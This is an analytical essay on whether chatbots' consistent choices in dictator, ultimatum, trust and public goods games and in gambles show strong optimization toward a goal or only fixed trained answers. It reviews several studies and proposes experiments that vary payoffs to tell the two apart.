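Suppose that receiving nothing upsets the recipient, at a cost of $10 that the goal of keeping money ignores. The average cost is $3 for the ten dictators, because three of them give nothing, and $6 for the quantilizer that samples from their top half, which is the most its guarantee allows. Taylor shows that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better by the stated goal. She also shows that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. MIRI notes that a great deal depends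 on how the designer specifies the distribution of ordinary actions.

Comparing a chatbot to a quantilizer helps separate how hard a system optimizes from how much its choices vary, though no one has suggested that a chatbot is a quantilizer. A quantilizer's *q* controls how hard it optimizes, but how much its choices vary also depends on how many good options the reference distribution contains.

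### The evidence that GPT-4 maximizes a joint payoff

The best evidence for optimization comes from comparing the models' choices with the best choices for various goals. Mei and colleagues started with a simpler family of goals, without the square roots:

*U* = *b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff.

A weight of 1 is purely selfish, 0 is purely selfless, and 0.5 averages the two payoffs. For each weight, the researchers calculated the highest utility a player could expect against randomly drawn human partners. They then took the proportion by which each actual choice fell short of that maximum, squared it and averaged the results. For example, when GPT-4 gives $50 as dictator, it keeps half of what a selfish player could keep, so its error at a weight of 1 is 0.5², or 0.25.

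Averaged over the games, GPT-4's error was lowest, at 0.03, with a weight of 0.5. People's error was 0.05 at that weight and lowest, at 0.04, with a weight of 0.6. Mei and colleagues conclude that the chatbots act as if they were maximizing the average of both players' payoffs, and that human behaviour is more varied and harder to predict.

This is better evidence than narrowness alone, because it measures how well the choices meet a stated goal. A player who made the same bad choice every time would have no spread but a large error. But most of the apparent success comes from how the games are built.

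#### Where every choice scores the same

At a weight of 0.5 on each player's payoff, every choice in the dictator game is optimal, because the two payoffs add up to $100 whatever the gift. The same is true for the banker in the trust game, who divides a fixed sum. It is also true in the public goods game, because a contributed dollar costs the giver 50 cents and earns each partner 50 cents, and the researchers averaged the giver's payoff with that of one partner.

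The next table shows the errors at a weight of 0.5 in the five roles where a player decides how much to hand over. The last column shows the errors for a simple program that always hands over half.

| Role | People | GPT-4 | A program that always chooses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ultimatum proposer | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Trust investor | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Trust banker | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
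| Public goods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The program matches GPT-4 in four of the roles and does slightly better in the fifth. Its error as investor comes from sending $50, which produces a total of $200 when $300 was possible. That shortfall of a third gives an error of about 0.11. Many people do worse because they invest less than half, but those who invest everything make no error.

In these five roles, the low error therefore gives us no reason to prefer "GPT-4 maximizes the average payoff" to "GPT-4 usually hands over half". The prisoner's dilemma does test the payoff goal separately. A player with that goal would cooperate, because cooperating raises the average of the two payoffs by $50 whatever the other player does. GPT-4 cooperated in 92% of sessions, which fits the goal, but the test is lenient because even a player who always defected would have an error of only about 0.02. Defecting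 still produces 87% of the best possible average.

The human error also includes differences between people's goals, because the researchers apply one weight to tens of thousands of people. Even if each person maximized their own goal perfectly, the group would still show an error. Under the square-root formula, the ten dictators' average error is 0.10 if we give them all a weight of 0.5, but zero if we give each dictator the weight that fits their own gift. A model can therefore have a lower error than the group because it has only one goal, even if it pursues that goal no better than each person pursues theirs.

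#### The narrowest responder did worst

Xie and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2024 chatbots. All five leading models came closest to maximizing the average of the two payoffs when each payoff had a weight of 0.5, but they were not consistently better than people at maximizing it.

| Player | Error at *b* = 0 (partner's payoff) | Error at *b* = 0.5 (average payoff) | Error at *b* = 1 (own payoff) |
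|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Every chatbot did better than people at maximizing its partner's payoff and worse at maximizing its own. If a narrow spread of choices showed strong optimization in general, the chatbots should have done better on both measures. We would expect this pattern from players who give about half, since many people give less.

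Llama 3.1 405B is an especially clear case of why constant answers are not necessarily a sign of strong optimization. As ultimatum responder, it always demanded $50. With the square-root formula, its error in that role was higher than people's at every weight. It was 0.41 at a weight of 0 and 0.14 at a weight of 1, compared with 0.23 and 0.09 for people.

Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so no positive weighting of the two payoffs can make rejecting better than accepting. A responder who also cares about being treated fairly could have good reason to demand $50, but then we'd be adding a new goal to explain the answer.

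### One goal in every game?

A system that strongly optimizes for one thing should pursue it in every game. Mei and colleagues found that the best-fitting weight on GPT-4's own payoff, relative to its partner's, was near 0.5 in most games but 1.0, or purely selfish, in the ultimatum game. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4's choices give its partner's money about as much weight as its own in most games, but none when the partner can veto the split.

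The change is less dramatic than it looks, because an equal offer is close to the most profitable one. GPT-4's error as proposer rounds to zero at every weight from 0.6 to 1 and is only 0.01 at 0.5. The responder's choices don't separate the goals well either. Accepting $1 is best both for a selfish player and for one who wants the largest joint payoff, because rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. A steady weight of about 0.6 would fit GPT-4's average behaviour about as well as 0.5 does, so the ultimatum game doesn't show whether GPT-4's goal changes or stays the same.

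Xie and colleagues tried to measure consistency directly. For each player and game, they plotted the error at every weight from 0 to 1, then calculated how far apart the curves for different games were on average. A higher score means less consistency.

| Player | Inconsistency, simple formula | Inconsistency, square-root formula |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.114 | 0.122 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.108 | 0.100 |
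| GPT-4o | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.118 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.143 | 0.133 |

With the simple formula, four of the five leading models were less consistent across games than the human crowd, even though the crowd mixes people with very different motives. Of all 17 chatbots, only Mistral Large 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored lower than the crowd, meaning their choices were more consistent. Llama 3 70B had the highest score, at 0.205. With the square-root formula, seven of the 17 scored lower than the crowd, so the ranking depends partly on which payoffs we assume the players care about.

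Making a narrow set of choices within each game clearly didn't lead to consistency across games. But the measure is flawed, because a player with one perfectly stable goal wouldn't score zero. A purely selfish player would, as dictator, give the partner none of the possible $100, for an error of 1 at a weight of 0. As ultimatum proposer, the same player would offer roughly half to avoid rejection, for an error of about 0.3 at the same weight. The two curves are far apart even though the goal never changed. The scores mix changes in the player's goal with changes in which choices serve that goal, so they are only weak evidence against a single goal.

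### Precision that a constant answer can't justify

Economists often allow for noise by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always. A common version gives option *k* the probability

P(*k*) = exp(λ*U*(*k*)) ÷ the sum of exp(λ*U*(*j*)) over all options *j*,

where λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player picks the best option almost every time. It's tempting to read a high λ as strong optimization. But we have to infer both the utility and the precision from the same choices, and a constant answer tells us very little about either.

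If a model always gives the same answer, we can choose a utility function that ranks that answer first and then make λ as large as we like. The square-root formula lets us do this for every possible gift. A model that always gives $25 looks like a precise maximizer with a weight of 0.634, and a program that always prints "50" looks like one with a weight of 0.5. Because any fixed gift would fit the claim that the model is optimizing, observing one is not evidence for that claim.

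Mei and colleagues and Xie and colleagues avoid an unlimited λ by fixing it at 1 and estimating only the weight. This creates a different problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a typical human partner costs a player $300 and earns the partner $400, so

log-odds of cooperating = λ × (400 − 700*b*).

With λ set to 1, Mei and colleagues estimate a weight of 0.572 for people, who cooperated 45% of the time, and 0.568 for GPT-4, which cooperated 92% of the time. They call the difference significant. GPT-4 cooperated about twice as often as people, but its estimated weight differed by less than 1%, because a λ of 1 makes the choice almost certain once one option is better by a few dollars.

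If we let λ vary, the same 92% fits both a player who weights the two payoffs equally and has a λ of about 0.05, and a selfless player with a λ of 0.006. The selfless player has a much stronger reason to cooperate but follows it much less reliably. We can't tell from one cooperation rate which description is right. A rate of 100% narrows the possibilities even less, because it fits any weight on the player's own payoff below 0.571, as long as λ is large enough.

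In the dictator game, the simple formula gives GPT-4 a fitted weight of 0.5. At that weight every gift has the same utility, so the model predicts that GPT-4 will choose among the gifts completely at random, but GPT-4 gave $50 every time. The estimate depends only on the average gift, which would also be $50 for a player who chose at random or flipped a coin between $0 and $100, so all three would get the same weight.

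With square roots, the formula does make $50 the most likely gift, but its predictions are still far from what GPT-4 did. At a weight of 0.5 and a λ of 1, it predicts a standard deviation of about $10 and a gift of exactly $50 in only about 4% of sessions.

### Optimization in training and optimization in choosing

A constant answer can also result from earlier optimization. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers did their work once, while the machine had to search for good moves in every game. He also notes that a Toyota Corolla can be called optimized because it serves its purpose far better than a random arrangement of parts would, although the engineers, rather than the car, did the optimizing.

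Training could lead a chatbot to the same $50 gift in two different ways. It may have made an equal split the automatic continuation of a dictator game prompt, or it may have produced a model that compares the possible splits in each session and chooses the fairest.

For this reason, we can't measure optimization by adding up the bits over repeated sessions. If the ten dictators are the reference, each $50 gift scores 1.32 bits for equality, so thirty in a row score almost 40. The program that prints "50" gets the same total. That total would be impressive if the player had to solve thirty separate problems, but if the answer was already in place before the first session, the other 29 repeat it without further work.

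Training may not have optimized very strongly either. Under the earlier tuning formula, a mild preference among raters can turn the ten dictators' distribution into one that gives $50 in 97% of sessions. Brute-force selection can produce a similar result. Suppose a program draws ten gifts at random from the ten dictators' distribution and returns an equal split if it finds one. It fails only when all ten draws miss, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Ten tries are therefore enough for an almost constant answer, whereas a 20-bit result would take about a million.

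Training also optimizes for something different from what a player in the game might want. If raters like equal splits, training will produce them whether or not the model has any goal concerning money, equality or the other player. Training is therefore very weak evidence about what the model is pursuing when it divides $100, even though it is strong evidence that the model was optimized.

Chatbots that reason before they answer are harder to judge. Some write out the payoffs, compare the options and choose one, which is optimization in the ordinary sense if the comparison determines the answer. But reasoning can also produce the same answer every time without this kind of optimization, as Gemma's did in Foster's outguessing game.

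### How much narrow choices should change our minds

Narrow choices show that the model chooses with little randomness under the experiment's prompt and settings, which helps in predicting what it will do. They would show the same about the printing program or a strong maximizer.

Whether a narrow set of choices makes strong optimization more likely depends on how often we'd see such choices without strong optimization. Suppose that, before looking at any games, we give a chatbot a 20% chance of strongly optimizing for something in them, and that a strong optimizer would have a 90% chance of making a narrow set of choices. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the rival explanations matter.

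| Chance that a chatbot makes narrow choices without strong optimization | Chance of strong optimization after we see narrow choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 85% | 21% |
| 95% | 19% |

Narrow choices would be major evidence of strong optimization if they were rare among weak optimizers. But preference tuning, fine-tuning on uniform examples and a single default role can each produce them, and they also appear in tasks with no payoff at stake, such as writing metaphors. So I would put chat-tuned models in the lower half of the table, where the update is small. In the last row, narrow choices are evidence against strong optimization, because strong optimizers sometimes vary their choices and the other chatbots almost never do.

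Repeating the same game adds little evidence that a chatbot is optimizing strongly. Yudkowsky suggests treating the claim that something has a goal as a hypothesis that the evidence must justify. We use some of the evidence to infer the goal and how strongly the player pursues it, and the hypothesis must then explain the remaining evidence better than a simpler description would. If a chatbot gives away $50 of its $100 in all thirty games, "it gives half" explains everything that "it strongly prefers equality" does and assumes less.

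Attributing a goal to a chatbot is useful only when the goal predicts choices in other games that the simpler rule, "it gives half," gets wrong. The evidence so far is mixed. An investor who wanted equality and expected nothing back would send $25, and one who wanted the largest total would send $100, but most of the leading chatbots of 2024 sent $50, as the simple rule predicts. As banker, though, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return $100 of $150. A rule about repaying the investor and sharing the profit predicts that amount, while the simple rule predicts $75.

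Varied choices can be more informative than constant ones. As the responder in an ultimatum game, GPT-4 accepted $1 in some sessions and demanded $50 in others, under the same prompt. It can't have been maximizing its own expected payoff every time, because demanding $50 means rejecting profitable offers. It might have pursued different goals in different sessions, or none. If it had always accepted $1, it could have been maximizing its own payoff, maximizing the joint payoff, or repeating a remembered textbook answer.

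## Experiments that tell goal-seeking from a fixed answer

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), one of OpenAI's GPT models accepted $1 in all 100 of its sessions as the responder in the ultimatum game. Repeating the same game wouldn't show whether the model was pursuing a goal or giving a fixed answer. Changing the payoffs might, because a model with a goal should change its choice when a different one serves that goal better, while a fixed answer would stay the same.

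Suppose the experimenter pays the responder $40 for rejecting. A responder who wants the most money for themselves should reject any offer below $40. One who wants the largest joint payoff should still accept $1, because the two players get $100 in total if the responder accepts and only $40 if the responder rejects.

### A gift that triples in value

In the dictator game, an experimenter can change the best choice by changing what a gift is worth to the recipient. If the experimenter triples every dollar given away, a dictator who gives *g* out of $100 keeps 100 − *g* and the recipient gets 3*g*. The joint payoff is 100 + 2*g*, so a player who maximizes it gives everything. A player who wants equal payoffs gives $25, which leaves both with $75. A player who always gives half still gives $50. The table also covers a version in which each dollar given is worth only a third of a dollar to the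 recipient.

| Player | Gift at face value | Gift tripled | Gift worth a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes own money | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Maximizes joint payoff | Any amount | $100 | $0 |
| Wants equal payoffs | $50 | $25 | $75 |
| Square-root formula, equal weights | $50 | $75 | $25 |
| Always gives half | $50 | $50 | $50 |

Three of the players give $50 in the ordinary game, but their choices in the other two versions distinguish all three. The equality-seeker and the player with the square-root formula change their giving in opposite directions.

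The table doesn't distinguish a selfish maximizer from a program that always prints "0". Telling them apart requires a game in which the dictator profits from giving. If each dollar given away returned $1.20 to the dictator, the selfish maximizer would give all $100, while the program would still give nothing.

A satisficer is also hard to tell from a fixed answer. A dictator who considers an equal split first, and accepts any split that leaves both players at least $40, still gives $50 when gifts are tripled, because that leaves the dictator $50 and the recipient $150. But if the recipient gets only 75 cents for each dollar given, a $50 gift leaves the recipient $37.50. The satisficer then has to give between about $53 and $60, while a dictator with a fixed answer still gives $50.

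The bomb risk game needs a similar change because its midpoint, 50 boxes, is also the choice with the highest expected score. DeepSeek and Qwen mostly opened 50 boxes in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. If players started with 50 points that the bomb would also destroy, the expected score for opening *k* boxes would be (50 + *k*)(100 − *k*)/100, which peaks at 25 boxes.

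### Tests that vary the price of giving

Economists have long used changes in the price of giving to check whether a person's choices fit any goal. Suppose a dictator divides 100 points. In the first round, a point is worth $2 to the dictator or $1 to the recipient, and in the second round the values are reversed. The dictator gives away 80 points in the first round, for payoffs of $40 and $80, and 20 points in the second, for payoffs of $80 and $40. In each round, the dictator could have produced the other round's payoffs and had 20 points left over, so no goal for which more money is better can explain both choices.

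The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of choices. The critical cost efficiency index measures how much we'd have to shrink the budgets to remove them. A perfectly consistent player scores 1, and the dictator above scores 0.80.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now obsolete. The model divided 100 points between itself and another person at 25 randomly drawn pairs of prices, and the researchers repeated this series 100 times. It made no contradictory choices in 81 of the 100 series. Its average score was 0.997, compared with 0.967 for people.

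That result doesn't show that the player is a maximizer, because a player who always gives half the points would score even higher. The product of the two payoffs is proportional to the share given times the share kept, which is largest at one half whatever the prices, so this fixed answer always maximizes the product and scores 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices.

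GPT-3.5 can't have split the points equally every time, because that would not have produced the contradictions in the other 19 series. Its scores also fell significantly when Chen and colleagues gave the same prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". A player with a stable goal for the payoffs would have made the same choices under either wording. GPT-3.5's choices under one wording therefore fit the maximization of some utility function, but no single function fits its choices under both.

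The estimated preferences differed much less among the model's runs than among people. But the main runs used a temperature of 0, so the low variation is unsurprising. The consistency scores didn't change at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.

More recently, Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate which goal fits models' choices. They found that most models favoured equal splits in dictator-style choices. They fitted a utility function equal to a player's own money minus separate penalties for having more or less than the other player. The models' estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than people's usually is. It was also easy to shift, for example by hiding the social context, which suggests that the models were following a norm triggered by the prompt's wording.

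A fitted utility function like this one predicts how much a dictator will give when the gift is tripled. Let β be the penalty for each dollar by which the dictator is ahead. In the ordinary game, giving a dollar narrows the gap by $2, so giving is worthwhile if β is above 0.5. When gifts triple, giving a dollar narrows the gap by $4, so β only has to exceed 0.25. When gifts lose two-thirds of their value, β has to exceed 0.75. A dictator with a β of 0.6 should therefore give $50 in the ordinary game, $25 when gifts triple and $0 when they lose value. Researchers could check predictions of this kind on the six two-option dictator games that Manning and Horton used, which have different payoffs and existing human answers.

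### Larger and smaller stakes

Raising the stakes is a weaker test, because it shouldn't change the best share for a dictator with a simple goal. A selfish dictator gives nothing out of any sum, and an equality-seeker gives half. An ultimatum proposer who wants money may have reason to offer a smaller share of a larger sum, since the responder would lose more money by rejecting it. In a 2011 Indian experiment with real payments, average offers fell from 24% when the sum was 20 rupees to 12% when it was 20,000.

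*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) repeated that experiment with ten models and added a dictator game. It used five stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees and two levels of prior wealth, with 150 queries for each combination. The table gives average shares for six models at three of the stakes, pooling the two wealth levels.

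| Model | Dictator: share given at 20 / 2,000 / 200,000 rupees | Ultimatum: share offered at 20 / 2,000 / 200,000 rupees |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1% / 0% / 0% | 6% / 4% / 2% |
| Opus 4.1 | 5% / 1% / 0% | 23% / 8% / 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% / 13% / 47% | 50% / 43% / 48% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50% / 20% / 50% | 39% / 40% / 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% / 50% / 49% | 17% / 32% / 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% / 12% / 2% | 6% / 0.3% / 0% |

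(The names are the paper's. Its list of product codes suggests that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Opus 4.5.)

Polachek and colleagues call a model strategic if it offers more when the other player can reject the offer. Five of the ten did: DeepSeek-R1, Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake). A fixed answer can't explain that difference, but the difference doesn't show that all five maximize their own money. As dictator, GPT-5.1 could have kept everything, but it often gave away nearly half.

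DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to a selfish maximizer. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee, though it often offered more. In the two passages of reasoning that the paper prints, it weighed keeping a larger share against the risk of rejection. It also cited what people usually offer in such experiments, so its calculation drew partly on remembered findings.

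Gemini 1.5 Pro also looks selfish, and it was the only model whose ultimatum offers fell steadily as the stakes rose. But at most stakes it gave more as dictator than it offered as proposer, and a player who wants money would do the opposite. At the highest stake it offered nothing, which a responder has no reason to accept.

All of these results are harder to interpret because the instructions state that a proposer "should offer the minimum possible amount", as the original Indian instructions did. A low offer could therefore come from following that advice rather than from pursuing money. GPT-4's lower offers in the ultimatum game may have the same cause, since that game's instructions give a longer argument for a minimal offer.

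We can calculate the spread from the standard errors the paper reports. As dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave an identical share in all 300 answers at four of the five stakes, but that share was 50% at three of them and 20% at the fourth. At the fifth, 20,000 rupees, its average and standard error are what we'd get if it always gave 50% at one wealth level and 20% at the other. So its choices barely varied within a prompt but changed between prompts. No obvious goal predicts this pattern, because the share fell in the middle of the range of stakes and returned to 50% at the top.

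When the researchers ended the ultimatum prompt with "Respond as if you are human", Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 queries, across every stake and both wealth levels. This was the clearest fixed share in the study. GPT-5.1's gifts, by contrast, varied widely when the stake was 20,000 rupees. Their standard deviation was about 24% of the stake, slightly more than for people's gifts on MobLab, although the 24% figure pools the two wealth levels.

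The prompt promised cash, but no model received any, so the experiment tested only how models respond to a larger number in the prompt. A model that treats the sum as fictional has no reason to play differently for 200,000 rupees than for 20.

### Human and AI opponents

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) varied the opponent as well as the stake. Six models played ultimatum games for $10 to $10,000 against a person or another AI, either for themselves or as advisers to a person. The design included at least 50 repetitions of each combination. The researchers also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept.

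| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Variation in offers explained by the stake and the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 84% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns: payoff-maximizing, human-like and altruistic (offering more than half). The same model could show different patterns in different versions of the game.

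The last column shows how much of the variation in offers came from changing the prompt. For four of the models, the stake and the types of player explained 84–94% of the variation, so little of it was between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 mini, whose average offer was closest to the textbook minimum, was one of the two models whose answers to the same prompt varied more.

Some of the shifts make sense for a player who wants money. DeepSeek offered people about half at every stake but usually offered AIs less, which could be profitable if AIs accept low offers. Yet when it advised a person playing against an AI for $10, it recommended offering about 10%, and when it played the AI responder in that game, it demanded about 27%, so it would have rejected the offer it recommended. Either DeepSeek was not maximizing money or it wrongly predicted how a model like itself would respond.

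Llama 3.3 70B changed its offers even more. With $10 to divide with another AI, it offered about 92% when playing for itself but advised a person to offer only about 7%. The most profitable offer depends on what the responder will accept, not on whose money is being divided. The difference therefore fits profit-seeking less well than a role-based norm of being generous with one's own imaginary money and careful with a client's.

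Araujo and Uhlig then tested payoff maximization directly. They assumed that people reject any offer below 25% and that an AI responder demands the average share the same model had demanded. Under these assumptions, a proposer facing a person can keep at most $75 of $100. Offering half gives up a third of that $75, and offering 10% loses all of it because the person rejects the offer.

Every model gave up a substantial part of the possible payoff in at least some versions. Playing for itself, GPT-5 mini lost about 8% against another AI but about 60% against people, because it often offered too little. A program that always offered half would have lost less against people, at 33%. GPT-5 mini's offers are therefore consistent with maximizing its payoff while expecting every responder to accept almost anything. The size of these losses depends on the 25% cutoff, which is only an assumption.

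The models' explanations often described rejection as the main danger and a generous offer as the safe choice. In one, Mistral recommended keeping $1 of $10. That sounds like a satisficer settling for any offer that won't be rejected. But Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reason doesn't reliably show how it arrived at its offer.

### A known last round

Repeated games are another way to change which choice is best. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used a public goods game in which each of four players has 20 tokens per round, and every contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each player. As in the version described earlier, a selfish player should contribute nothing in a known last round.

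If the game might continue, contributing can pay. Suppose everyone contributes fully until somebody stops, after which nobody contributes again. Cooperating earns 32 tokens a round, while stopping earns 44 once and 20 in each later round. With a probability *p* of another round, cooperating is at least as profitable if

32/(1 − *p*) ≥ 44 + 20*p*/(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be at least one half. A player who maximizes the joint payoff should contribute everything in every round of either version, because each token returns 1.6 tokens to the group.

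Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. The largest chat-tuned version, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt identified the last round, the model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature except one. Contributions from smaller models and base models did not depend on whether or when the game ended.

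Teo concludes that the model retrieves a level of cooperation for each broad type of game and doesn't reason backwards from the end. Recall fits both results, but a norm of matching others fits another part of the data. The 32B model contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token that the other players contributed on average, much as cooperative people do. Neither a selfish player in a single round nor a joint-payoff maximizer would respond to others' contributions.

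Teo did report how much choices varied. People's first-round choices scored 0.200 for spread, compared with 0.109 for a single configuration of the model and 0.179 for different configurations pooled together. The wider spread came with no sign of better play, since no configuration reproduced the decline in people's contributions.

More capable models may behave differently from Qwen. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark of twenty-five models by Affonso, in which frontier models stopped cooperating in the last round. A model maximizing its own money would do this, but so would one recalling the argument for it from textbooks.

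A bonus for cooperating could separate goal-seeking from a fixed answer. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier gets an extra $400 for cooperating in the final round. If the other player cooperates, cooperation then pays $800 and defection $700. If the other player defects, cooperation pays $400 and defection $300. A maximizer should therefore cooperate in that round, while a model repeating the textbook answer would still defect. *SODE* (2026) describes a test of learning that could also help. Five agents play ten-round games in pairs over many episodes, and the test measures whether the first defection moves to earlier rounds, as it does among people who gradually learn to reason backwards.

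### Reasoning models and conversational models

The clearest evidence of maximization comes from gambles, where no second player complicates the goal. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between two options with different payoffs and probabilities. They varied the order of the options and whether they were presented as gains or losses, and sometimes replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past outcomes. Each model answered each version ten times at a temperature of 1.

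The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like a player who always picks the higher expected payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. For conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations with that player's choices were below 0.5. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, but the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff.

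Ge and colleagues also measured how often each player made its more common choice in each version, averaged over all versions. Every leading model was more consistent than the pool of people, and reasoning models were generally somewhat more consistent than conversational ones. The choices of both kinds of model therefore varied little, but mainly the reasoning models' choices followed the payoffs. Conversational models often changed their answer when only the order of the options changed, which a maximizer has no reason to do.

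Training for mathematical reasoning seems to account for much of the difference. Among open models, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a maximizer, but the ordinary chat version didn't. The evidence covers only three basic pairs of gambles, though, and finding the better option in each pair takes a line of arithmetic. It shows that reasoning models pursue expected payoff in easy problems, but it is little help in judging how strongly they could optimize.

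Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a similar effect within single models. With reasoning on, models followed the basic axioms of rational choice more closely, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. When it used reasoning, a small Qwen3 model switched sharply from the safe option to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value exceeded the safe option's.

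But the goal was easy to replace. When the prompt told the model to feel fear, it stopped tracking payoffs and almost never gambled, no matter how good the odds were. A researcher who saw only these responses could have mistaken the nearly fixed answer for a strong preference for safety.

A model that maximizes money in gambles may not do so when another player is involved. Ge and colleagues put both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 in their reasoning group, but as dictators in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 kept nearly everything while GPT-5.1 often gave away almost half.

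### Choosing the goal before the test

Even when an experiment changes the payoffs, a researcher can choose the utility function after seeing the results. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a utility function in which a dictator who gives less than the social norm suffers a psychological penalty. The penalty grows with the size of the shortfall and with the dictator's tendency to follow rules. If the penalty is large enough, following the norm maximizes the dictator's utility.

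Tripling the gift doesn't remove this freedom. If the norm is "give half the money", the best gift is still $50, and if it is "leave both players with the same amount", the best gift is $25. A researcher could explain either result by choosing the norm afterwards. Asking the model separately what a dictator should give, as suggested earlier, would fix the prediction in advance.

Changing the price also can't distinguish maximizing the product of the payoffs from following a rule of giving half, because giving half maximizes the product at every price. The earlier game with unequal starting amounts would distinguish them, because the product is then largest when both players end up with the same amount.

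In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to fix a model's goal in advance. They use its choices in one game to infer how much it values its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, then use the result to predict its choices in another game. They also estimate how far ahead the model plans, how precisely it picks the best action, and how strongly it tends to repeat its last action. Without that last estimate, they could mistake a habit for a preference.

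The three games were a public goods game, a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and a game where players draw on a common resource. Models fitted to choices in one game partly predicted choices in the others. Preferences inferred from 15 standard tests, including tests of generosity, didn't consistently predict play in any of the three games. So a dictator-style choice may be a poor guide to what a chatbot does when several goals conflict.

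The transfer between games is evidence that the language models use something more general than a separate remembered answer to each. But the fitted models combine preferences with habits and planning limits, so their successful predictions may not be due to the preferences. Abels and colleagues also gave the language models personas with stated priorities throughout, such as concern for the environment. These instructions stay the same from one game to the next, so they could explain the transfer. The default assistant, whose narrow choices are at issue here, has no such instructions.
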